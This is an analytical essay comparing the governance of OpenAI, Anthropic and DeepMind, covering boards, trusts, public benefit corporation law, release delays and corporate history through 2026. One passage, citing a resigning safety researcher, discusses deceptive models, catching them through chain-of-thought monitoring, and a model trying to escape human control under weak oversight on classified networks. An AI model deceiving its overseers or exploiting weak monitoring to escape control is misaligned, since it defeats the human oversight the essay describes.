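A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody can buy control of it. Its directors usually choose their own successors. If the directors neglect the nonprofit's purpose, the main outsider who can take them to court is a state attorney general. OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates.

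OpenAI's 2019 structure gave its safety mission about as much formal control as a mission can have. OpenAI moved its staff and operations into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest, but the nonprofit's directors had full control of the subsidiary. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors' only obligation was apparently to carry out the mission. OpenAI warned investors that they might lose everything and told them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

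The profit cap was a separate arrangement that limited investors' returns but did not affect voting rights. Each investor could receive up to a fixed multiple of the sum invested, and any further profit went to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the multiple at 100 for its first round of investors, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. It said it expected lower multiples in later rounds. The subsidiary also limited what employees could earn from their share of the profits.

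OpenAI's cap on investors' returns probably had little effect on safety decisions. Until investors had earned 100 times their original stake, they had the same incentive to seek more profit as ordinary shareholders. If advanced AI had made OpenAI extraordinarily rich, the cap would have sent much of the wealth to a charity, but it would not have prevented the company from taking reckless risks to earn it.

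Venture investors expect most of their investments to fail and count on a few enormous successes to pay for the rest, so they had good reason to dislike a cap on what they could earn from OpenAI. OpenAI gave up the cap after six years. The Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on its removal, which Fried and Reiter describe as apparently part of the reason. SoftBank didn't need a vote to get rid of the cap, because OpenAI needed its money. OpenAI said in December 2024 that it wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

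### What Delaware law asks of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation (PBC), the form Anthropic had used from the beginning. Directors of a Delaware PBC must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit stated in its charter. According to Fried and Reiter, neither the statute nor any court has explained how to balance these interests when they conflict. Managers of ordinary companies can give up some profit for the public good if the sacrifice is modest, subtle or occasional, while managers of a PBC can do so openly, on a large scale and for years.

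Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate the difference in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong owner, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to shareholders, because he offered so much more than their advisers said the company was worth. Directors of a PBC could have weighed their distrust of Musk against the price.

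Directors must take into account the interests of people who own no shares, but only shareholders can sue them for failing to strike the balance. To sue the directors of a private PBC, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of its shares. In a listed PBC, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore made it much easier to take its directors to court. At a valuation of $1 trillion, a 2% stake would cost $20 billion, whereas a small charity that thinks Anthropic is reckless could afford $2 million of stock.

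A suit over the balancing duty is much easier to bring than to win, because a director satisfies the duty with any decision that is informed, free of conflicts of interest and one that some person of sound judgment would approve. A three-month delay for extra tests would almost certainly meet this standard, and a decision to skip the tests usually would too.

The stated benefit offers little protection by itself. Unless its charter sets a higher bar, a PBC can rewrite its public benefit or become an ordinary company with the approval of its board and the holders of a majority of voting shares. Anthropic has reworded its benefit once. Its 2021 charter referred to developing AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to documents that Willison (2026) found, while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Neither wording gives directors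 a way to judge how much risk is too much. PBC status is also no help when money runs short, because creditors can collect from a PBC as they can from any other company.

### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

OpenAI originally planned to leave its nonprofit with a large shareholding but no control. It needed the consent of the two attorneys general, who insisted that the nonprofit stay in charge. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can acquire more if the company reaches a certain valuation. Microsoft owns 27%, and the remaining 47% belongs to other investors and to current and former employees.

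The Foundation controls the board regardless of these percentages. It has a majority in elections of directors for as long as it keeps a single share of a special class of stock. It alone appoints directors, and it can remove any of them. The other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree. This gives them little control, because the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seats with people it chooses. The Foundation can also veto changes to the company's public benefit and some major transactions.

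The attorneys general set further conditions:

- On safety and security questions, directors must consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests. Shareholders cannot hold them liable for doing so.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can require precautions. It can even halt the release of a model that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board.
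- A majority of the company's directors must be independent of its management.
- The Foundation must use its power over the board to further the mission. The attorneys general can apparently intervene if it does not.

The first condition replaces the vague balancing duty with a clear priority. It applies broadly because the attorneys general define safety and security issues to include everything the committee does or decides, so the committee can largely determine which questions fall under the rule. No term reported for Anthropic puts safety above profit so explicitly.

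However, the boards of the Foundation and the company overlap heavily. Initially, all but one of the Foundation's directors sat on both. Jesse Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board himself (*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, 2026). The Foundation also has a financial reason to avoid delays, since its 26% stake loses value when the company does.

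OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried thinks this matters little, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. He worries more that the structure may lower the price of OpenAI's shares when it goes public, and that the company will then ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Both attorneys general are elected, and their successors may care less about the conditions.

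### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic had no nonprofit parent, so its founders could choose what powers to give the trustees of the trust it set up in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by the company's outside lawyers, explains that the trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which lets the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, there were to be five trustees, with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and the arrangement was meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

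For three years, outsiders had to guess at many of the other terms. In May 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. As late as 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that Anthropic had not disclosed the rules. Four days later, the company filed the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

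The trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The cover of Anthropic's prospectus says only that the trust's appointees are a majority. A single special share gives the founders 50.1% of general votes, which effectively lets them choose the other three directors. Selling more ordinary shares to the public does not dilute that percentage. Two charities that own shares have also irrevocably given their votes to Dario Amodei.

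The trustees choose directors and advise but, according to the prospectus, have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Bilanz reported that the trust can block important decisions, but on most matters it would have to act through the directors it elects. Under the charter in force in October 2026, Anthropic also had to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to another party.

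The trustees have not always used their power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board shortly before the offering, when one of the trust's four seats was empty. Its occupant had resigned in May, and the trustees had not named a replacement by early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with Amodei, the chief executive, entitled to break a tie. If the two groups had disagreed about a release, he would have made the decision, even though the trust was entitled to elect a majority of the board.

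Ending the trust now takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, NPR reports. This is a large change from the rule that Fried and Reiter described in May 2026, which let a supermajority of stockholders remove the trustees. Fried had praised that "kill switch" because trustees who feared dismissal would avoid going too far. Investors can no longer use it without the founders, so the pressure on trustees has shifted from investors toward the founders, whose company they oversee.

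How much the shareholder vote adds depends on who can vote. If the founders' special share counts, seven founders who agree need no one else's votes. But Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor whom NPR interviewed, describes the danger as an alliance of founders and employees, which fits Mowshowitz's reading. Employees hold their own class of voting stock but lose it if they join a competitor, so an employee who left for a rival in protest at weaker safety would have no vote on the change.

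In either case, a single founder can block the trust's dissolution. If most of the continuing founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes generally follow those of the ordinary voting shareholders, according to Popular AI. Mowshowitz expects the trust to control the company once enough founders have left.

The public has little recourse if the trustees neglect their task. Under the original agreement, the company and groups of stockholders who had owned enough of it for long enough could enforce the trust's terms. The trust is not a charity, so no attorney general supervises it the way two supervise the OpenAI Foundation. It also has no money to offer in a crisis, because its Class T shares carry no right to profits. If Anthropic ran short of cash, the trustees could choose directors willing to make sacrifices, but they could not replace the lost revenue.

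### A delay of three months

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would bring in $2 billion a month (an invented figure), and the four directors elected by the trust want three more months of tests. They outvote the other three, and management has to wait. Founders who object cannot dismiss the four directors, but they can ask the trustees to do so, or they can dissolve the trust if all seven founders agree and they win a shareholder vote. Shareholders can sue, but they would have to show that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or irrational, and the three months would probably be over before a court ruled.

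Anthropic could afford the delay. It would lose $6 billion in revenue, less than 5% of the $131 billion in cash that Mowshowitz counts. But its contracts could make the delay more expensive. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. If Anthropic missed a target because it had held back a model, it might also have to wait for that money.

People inside the company may worry more about the share price than about the lost revenue. NPR puts employees' combined equity at an estimated $232 billion. If news of the delay lowered the share price by 5%, they would lose $11.6 billion, almost twice the lost revenue. Each co-founder's stake, worth more than $20 billion, would fall by over $1 billion, though the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Tallarita uses this kind of delay, in which a company holds back a model for a couple of months to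 do extra tests, as an example of a decision that could set founders and employees against the trustees.

OpenAI's directors would have a stronger legal position in the same situation, because their charter requires them to disregard shareholders' interests on a question like this. Only the Foundation could overrule them. At DeepMind, whose proposed independent board was never created, Google would decide.

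Suppose the directors want to release the model immediately and somebody else thinks it needs three more months. OpenAI's safety committee could halt the release in time. Anthropic's trustees can't halt a single release, so they would have to replace directors before the launch date. A shareholder's lawsuit would almost certainly come too late.

| Who | Can they force a release the directors want to delay? | Can they stop a release the directors want? |
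|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Yes, by replacing directors | Yes, through its safety committee or by replacing directors |
| OpenAI's other shareholders | No | No |
| Attorneys general | No | Perhaps, if the Foundation or its committee neglects the mission |
| Anthropic's trustees | Yes, by replacing directors | Yes, by replacing directors in time |
| Anthropic's founders | Only by persuading the trustees or dissolving the trust | Not with their votes alone, though those who run the company could refuse to launch |
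| Anthropic's public shareholders | No, but they can sue | No, but they can sue |
| Lenders and suppliers | No, but they can make a delay expensive | No |

Under both companies' rules, a cautious board can wait fairly easily, but it is hard for anyone outside the guardians' circle to force an incautious board to wait. Waiting also improves safety less if rivals carry on. Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians at one or two companies can benefit society much, since companies without guardians will rush to take any profitable opportunities the others give up.

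### Amoral drift and the defence of discretion

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described a process they called "amoral drift". Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 with an expensive precaution in place and $120 without it. A bidder who cares only about profit offers $110 a share. Shareholders who refuse to sell will get no more than $110 if the bid succeeds, and their shares will still be worth $100 if it fails. Each has too few shares to affect the outcome, so even those who would have voted for the precaution have a reason to sell. The bidder wins and drops the precaution, although most shareholders may have wanted to keep it. Each seller has relied on the excuse Glover examined, that refusing would have made no difference.

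A bidder could not force amoral drift on either AI company by buying its shares. Buying every ordinary share in Anthropic would not be enough to outvote the founders, and the OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors. Legal scholars have therefore looked for other ways drift could happen. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, calls employees with equity "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about the social mission, according to Fried and Reiter's summary. The note concludes that drift may be "inevitable". Gad Weiss, whose work Fried and Reiter also survey, points to investors who pay in stages and can press a company to care less about safety before each payment. Tallarita wrote in 2023 that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive".

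OpenAI's history partly supports this view. SoftBank's condition helped to end the profit cap, as the theory predicts. But OpenAI also wanted to end the nonprofit's control, and failed because two public officials withheld their consent. Drift was therefore not inevitable when someone who didn't need the company's money had a veto. Anthropic's founders can veto ending the trust, but they have a financial stake in the company because they own shares worth billions.

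Defenders of these structures can reply that the law's vagueness also protects cautious directors. A PBC's directors have the discretion to hold back a risky model as well as to release it, and a court will not second-guess an informed and honest decision to wait. Directors of an ordinary company would have to justify the same delay as good for shareholders in the long run. They often could, since a catastrophe would be bad for business, but that is harder to argue when the likely victims are outsiders and the lost revenue is certain.

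Fried and Reiter worry instead that guardians with too much discretion may do too much, and argue that they can hurt investors and defeat their own mission at the same time. When Ben & Jerry's independent directors tried to end the brand's sales in Israel, its parent, Unilever, gave the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell there. Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman, apparently in part over safety, lost their own seats. These examples suggest that guardians who want to keep their power have to use it sparingly, though two failures do not establish a rule. In both cases the guardians acted suddenly against people who had the means to fight back, and a three-month delay is a much smaller provocation.

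The law lets directors favour either safety or profit, but they face more pressure to favour profit. If they delay a profitable model, investors, employees and suppliers lose money and know whom to blame, whereas many of the people put at risk by a dangerous model own no shares and cannot sue. Broad discretion protects a cautious board majority only if there is one, so much depends on whom the guardians appoint.

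Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body, and its choices of directors fit that description. According to loops, who inferred one of the three names by elimination, the trust's directors serving in October 2026 were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. None of them became known for work in AI safety. Narasimhan's experience may be more relevant than it looks, since drug companies routinely spend years testing a product before they can sell it.

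## DeepMind under Google, 2010 to 2026

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010 to build artificial general intelligence. Legg had predicted that AI running amok would be the biggest existential risk to humans this century, according to *Machine learning*, an Economist article from the time of the sale to Google. According to *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's (2026) history of the company, Hassabis hoped to reduce the danger by gathering the best researchers in one team, as the Manhattan Project had, so that they would have no rivals and no reason to hurry.

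DeepMind's main early investor was the billionaire Peter Thiel. Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to a 2010 conference that Thiel funded, because he wanted a minute of Thiel's time. Thiel put up £1.4 million of the first £2 million, according to Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google* in The Economist's magazine 1843. A year before they met, Thiel had said his biggest fear was that superhuman AI would take too long to arrive, not that there would be a robot uprising.

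By late 2012, Thiel thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream, and declined to invest more. Accounts differ on how badly the company needed a buyer. Mallaby writes that money was getting tight and that Hassabis resented the time he spent raising it. Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to pay for research by designing games. Both may be right, since DeepMind could have had enough money for the next year or two but not for a project that would need more and more computing power.

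Facebook offered more than Google did, but Hassabis concluded that Mark Zuckerberg saw AI as no more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk, already an investor, also tried to buy the company. Google could credibly promise the computing power, and it bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. Thiel and the other early investors earned a 5,000% return.

The founders obtained two promises about safety and ethics. Hassabis told Wired in 2015 that the terms of the sale ruled out military or surveillance use of DeepMind's technology, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*. The founders also asked for an ethics board. According to one of Hodson's anonymous sources, a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement gave such a board control of any AGI that DeepMind might build and prevented Google from unilaterally taking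 over DeepMind's intellectual property.

The main weakness of these promises, which good drafting could not remove, was that Google owned all of DeepMind after the sale. In any contract between the two companies, Google could replace the other party's directors. Outsiders cannot tell whether the founders could have sued in their own names, because neither company published the agreement.

### One meeting of the safety board

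DeepMind's safety board met once, in August 2015, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans, and within months they were backing OpenAI, a new rival. Hassabis had invited them in good faith and felt that they had double-crossed him.

The board's failure is stronger evidence about its members than about safety boards in general. DeepMind wanted people who understood advanced AI and had the standing to challenge Google. Few people fitted that description in 2015, and some of them were rich enough to start a competitor. The board also contributed to a race between several laboratories, the outcome Hassabis most wanted to avoid.

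Hodson's account is hard to reconcile with Mallaby's. Hodson reported in 2019 that an ethics board existed, with a secret membership that included all three founders. Hodson's source insisted that the board gave DeepMind solid legal backing and was not cosmetic. In *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, Singh (2021) wrote that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review the laboratory's work. One possible explanation is that DeepMind's strongest guarantee, the contract, covered only AGI. Its board would then have had nothing to decide, because AGI did not yet exist, and Google's own reviewers would have handled current projects.

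### Negotiating for independence

Much of what outsiders know about the next six years comes from the memories of people who took part. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, and also spoke to Suleyman, who is now estranged from Hassabis, and to rivals such as Ilya Sutskever. Hodson interviewed 25 people, most of them anonymously, but Hassabis refused to take part. The participants have reputations to protect, and the terms of a deal that was never completed are hard to check.

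After the safety board's only meeting, the founders sought a separate legal status for DeepMind. Mallaby describes a proposed board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (Google's new parent company) and three independents. If each company's members voted together, either side would have needed two of the independents to win. By 2016 the negotiators had a term sheet, a usually non-binding outline of a deal.

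Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in 2015, objected that AI was central to Google's products. That was a reasonable objection for a chief executive to make, because Google would have been handing a share of control over its core technology to people it could not dismiss, whereas a holding company risks little when it gives a speculative venture its freedom. Google also had less reason to loosen its hold as DeepMind's success made the laboratory look more valuable. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go in a match that 280 million people watched.

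The founders then planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion despite his part in founding OpenAI. Their position seemed to improve in 2018 with a second term sheet, which would have given DeepMind $15 billion over ten years, or $1.5 billion a year, more than three times what it spent in 2017.

The nine-member board would have limited Google's control, and the ten-year budget would have made DeepMind less dependent on Google, which could not have threatened to cut its funding each year. No later arrangement at OpenAI or Anthropic has guaranteed a safety-minded laboratory that much income without customers. But this second deal also collapsed, and DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that Google had called off the talks, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. The founders' proposals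 had included a partial spinout and a legal form that nonprofit groups use.

While these talks went on, Google took over part of the laboratory. Suleyman ran DeepMind Health, which worked with British hospitals, and had promised in 2016 that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". In November 2018 DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice before announcing that the division would join Google Health. DeepMind replied to Hodson that no contract had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospital's consent. Even so, it was now up to Google whether to keep a promise that had seemed to depend on DeepMind being separate.

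DeepMind's founders were also less willing to share formal power than they wanted Google to be. Suleyman, who pressed Google hardest for a safety board, had set up an independent panel to review DeepMind's health work. One panel member, Mike Bracken, asked for the powers of a non-executive director, and Suleyman scoffed, according to several people familiar with the event. DeepMind said it did not recall the exchange. Bracken resigned in December 2017, worried that the panel was just for show. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that members' freedom to speak in public made the panel more radical than Bracken had expected.

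### Whether DeepMind could have walked away

The outside money looked ample in 2017. The table compares the three sums under discussion with DeepMind's total spending that year ($442 million) and Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 ($9.9 billion).

| Sum | Would last, at DeepMind's 2017 spending | Would last, at Anthropic's 2026 compute spending |
|---|---|---|
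| $1 billion (Hoffman's pledge) | 2.3 years | 9 days |
| $5 billion (the outside plan) | 11 years | 46 days |
| $15 billion (the 2018 term sheet) | 34 years | 139 days |

Nobody in 2017 could have been sure that costs would rise so much. An independent DeepMind would have needed to raise money again within a few years, probably by selling products, as OpenAI and Anthropic later did.

DeepMind could not easily have become independent of Google. Google was the only shareholder, so outside investors could not buy the company unless Google sold it. The founders could have resigned and started again, but without DeepMind's code or Google's chips. They would also have given up a lot of money. Hodson estimated that Hassabis's stock from the sale was worth about £100 million, and reported that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their payouts.

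Their best asset was their staff, many of whom felt closer to Hassabis than to Google. Google would rather have had them in a semi-independent laboratory than at Facebook. Anthropic's founders later showed that a group of researchers can leave a well-funded laboratory and raise enough money to compete, but they left when language models were closer to earning money. In 2017 DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services and still lost £282 million, and it had no obvious way to repay outside investors. Hoffman's pledge was only a fifth of the target, and pledges can fall short, as those to OpenAI did.

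Leaving to found a smaller laboratory was therefore feasible, but keeping pace with Google would have been risky. Even a successful departure might not have made the world safer. Google would have kept Google Brain, its other AI research group, and the field would have gained a competitor, which raises the risk in most of the race models. The case for leaving depends on k. If Hassabis expected Google to weaken DeepMind's aims and thought he could protect them better elsewhere, an extra competitor might have been worth the added risk, though outside investors would have had demands too.

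By 2026 departures of this kind had become easier. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, and Google agreed to invest in it and supply its cloud computing, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Dean said the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. But he plans to work on scientific discovery, and Google might be less willing to support a former executive who wanted to take its main AI models out of its control.

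### The merger and the lapsed promise on weapons

Until late 2022, AI companies were fairly cautious about releasing their models. Mallaby thinks they lost their incentive to be cautious once consumers embraced ChatGPT. In April 2023, Hassabis told him that this was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". That month, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to keep from falling behind, as Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*.

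Hassabis became head of the merged laboratory. He had lost the argument over independence, but he was now in charge of the models in Google's products, which he would not have been if he had left in 2017. Someone who believes in influence from inside can fairly count this as a gain. But Google had given him the job to catch up with a competitor, which left less room for caution than the secluded project he had once imagined.

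The promise about weapons lapsed in stages. In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract called Project Maven, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It also dropped a bid for a $10 billion contract. For a while, all of Google accepted limits much like those DeepMind had asked for, in large part because Google's own staff had protested. The separate clause from the 2014 sale disappeared over several corporate restructurings, according to TIME.

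In February 2025 Google removed both prohibitions from its principles, as Fortune (2025) reported. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, Google's *Responsible AI*, which cites a global competition for AI leadership and argues that democracies should lead. Instead of listing forbidden uses, Google now weighs whether the benefits of a project "substantially outweigh potential risks". The same announcement presented a stricter version of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's procedure for testing its most capable models, with a new part on AI systems that might deliberately undermine human control. Google therefore abandoned its promise not to build weapons on the same day that it strengthened its written commitments to preventing an AI catastrophe, which is a separate mission.

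Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on the 2014 promise for the chance to build AGI. Hassabis said no. He argued that the world had become more dangerous and that companies needed to work with governments, but said "nothing's changed about our principles". His reasons for changing the policy are serious, and many people who worry about AI share them. But he is wrong that nothing changed, because Google deleted its list of things it would not do.

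In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no veto over lawful operations and requires Google to help adjust its safety settings at the government's request. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 580 employees signed a letter against the deal. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, so a refusal by Google could have been expensive.

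The contract may also matter for catastrophic risk. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026), a safety researcher who resigned over the deal, points out that one of the best ways to catch a deceptive model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Google's engineers cannot do this on an isolated military network, and Turner expects that by default nobody there will be trained to do it. This is partly guesswork, because the details of the installation are secret. If he is right, a model trying to escape human control would face weak oversight in a place with unusually powerful users.

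### Hassabis's case for influence from inside

Hassabis told Mallaby that he had first wanted safety arrangements that required no trust in Google, but came to think them unrealistic. He thought that even a board set up to protect safety would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and that a safety charter written years in advance would probably set the wrong limits. He decided instead to build real trust by "leaning into Google rather than leaning out". He reasoned that someone who takes part in decisions can help settle safety questions as they arise, and that shared successes make colleagues more willing to listen. He described the change as growing up, from an idealist into a realist.

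Some of Hassabis's reasoning holds up well. DeepMind's safety board did fail, OpenAI's board lost its fight with Altman in 2023 despite having every formal power it needed, and nobody writing a charter in 2014 could have anticipated language models. However, Hassabis reached these conclusions after Google had refused him the structure he wanted, and anyone in his place would have been tempted to describe a defeat as a lesson. His experience is also weak evidence of how a board with legal powers would have worked at DeepMind, because Google never agreed to one.

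Mallaby thinks having a well-meaning person at the table offers little reassurance. Turner adds that such a person faces the same pressure as a board, but with less transparency and with worse incentives, because they have shares in the company, friendships with colleagues and a self-image tied to the job. Turner had proposed a compromise between a powerful board and personal trust, in which seven senior employees would review military contracts. They could not block a contract and could delay it by at most ten days, but a yearly report to Google's AI staff would disclose any decision to overrule them. Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy staff, but Turner received no assessment before Google signed the deal. One weakness was that the proposal relied on Google's chief scientist to appoint the reviewers, and Dean, who held that post, left four months after the deal.

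Influence from inside can be tested by looking for costly decisions, in which Google gave up money or competitive position for the sake of safety and would not have done so without DeepMind's leaders. The public record has a few candidates:

- In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Bloomberg, which Turner quotes, saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review, although Google officially cited a lack of resources. This is the best evidence that somebody inside could still say no. Nothing in the report connects the decision to Hassabis, and the sum was small for Google.
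- Around 2019 Hassabis turned down OpenAI's offer of a joint venture on advanced AI, according to four people familiar with the episode. He later gave low priority to a project on financial trading that had led to talks with BlackRock. These choices may have cost Google revenue, but they fit a preference for science at least as well as a concern for safety.
- Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines in 2026, which from outside could pass for caution. Engineers told Nolan that the company had neglected coding abilities, and some of Axios' sources blamed low morale.
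- DeepMind's researchers publish on safety, and Google applies the Frontier Safety Framework to its models. This work is real and probably owes a lot to DeepMind's founders, but other large developers have similar frameworks, and Google might have written one without them.

None of these is a clear case of Google giving up something valuable because DeepMind's leaders asked it to. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, and outsiders would not see harm averted in a private meeting. The Pentagon contract is still a problem for Hassabis's argument. He had once obtained a promise on the issue, and hundreds of employees were on record supporting limits, but the contract contained no binding restriction. He may not have pressed the point. A year earlier he had said that companies needed to work with governments, so the contract may reflect a change in his views rather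 than a lack of influence. Either way, people who had relied on his presence as a safeguard did not get a binding restriction.

Personal influence also lasts only as long as the person stays in the position. Larry Page, the Google founder most sympathetic to DeepMind, stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in 2019, and Pichai replaced him. In August 2026 Hassabis handed over daily management of the laboratory and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, saying he wanted time to "help influence what is to come". His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, works in California, reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive. Three engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

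Some of DeepMind's London staff have drawn the opposite conclusion to Hassabis and are again seeking formal power. In May 2026, after the Pentagon deal, they began the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI laboratory. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service.

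## OpenAI from donations to investors, 2015 to 2026

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up programme Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, which collects messages released through Musk's later lawsuit and on OpenAI's blog. A month later Altman suggested that researchers' pay should have nothing to do with what they built, which would remove some of the conflict of interest. The founders also discussed a safety board that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to trial exhibits that The Verge described.

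OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015. In its announcement, OpenAI (2015) called its research "free from financial obligations" and said this would help it focus on benefiting people. Its donors had committed $1 billion, and it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years.

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding "hopeless", and promised to cover whatever other donors did not, according to OpenAI (2024). The nonprofit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else, or about 13% of the announced sum. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported Musk's testimony that he gave roughly $38 million in quarterly donations and rent. OpenAI had no dependable way to make donors pay what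 they had announced.

In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of cloud computing for $10 million, but wanted OpenAI to "evangelize" the service to other researchers in return. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous. Within days, Microsoft dropped that requirement and agreed that either side could end the deal at any time. OpenAI could negotiate these changes partly because it did not yet depend on any one supplier.

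### Why donations seemed too small

OpenAI's leaders changed their minds about money in 2017, while they were training a program to play the video game Dota 2. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, reported in June that one experiment could now run across hundreds of chips, so a competitive laboratory needed 10 to 100 times as much hardware as before. In July he asked to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000. He estimated the cost at no more than $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run them for a year, and guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware.

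Donors could have paid for Sutskever's immediate request for chips. OpenAI spent about $32 million in 2017 and raised just under $50 million in 2018, roughly enough to repeat its 2017 budget and buy the chips. The argument for taking investors' money depended on his forecast that spending would have to grow exponentially. He was right about the growth, but his $10 billion total was too low, since OpenAI later committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026 alone.

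By summer 2017, Musk and the other leaders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who would run it. According to a second account by OpenAI (2024), *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, control of the board and the post of chief executive. His wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose. OpenAI published this account to fight Musk's lawsuit, and the emails it reproduces are slightly more favorable to him than its summary. He wrote that his initial control would "change quickly" as others joined the board, and that he would eventually be comfortable with a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen.

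Brockman and Sutskever turned Musk down in a letter on 20 September. They wrote that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" and should not adopt a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They also told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that they had not objected to Musk's control sooner because they expected their own shares to be valuable. The prospect of equity had therefore begun to affect the judgment of OpenAI's leaders before it had any investors.

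Musk replied nine minutes later that he would no longer fund OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool providing free funding for their start-up. His donations had apparently already stopped, since PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* dates them from December 2015 to May 2017. Reid Hoffman, another donor, covered salaries in the meantime.

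OpenAI's leaders considered at least five ways to raise money in 2017 and 2018.

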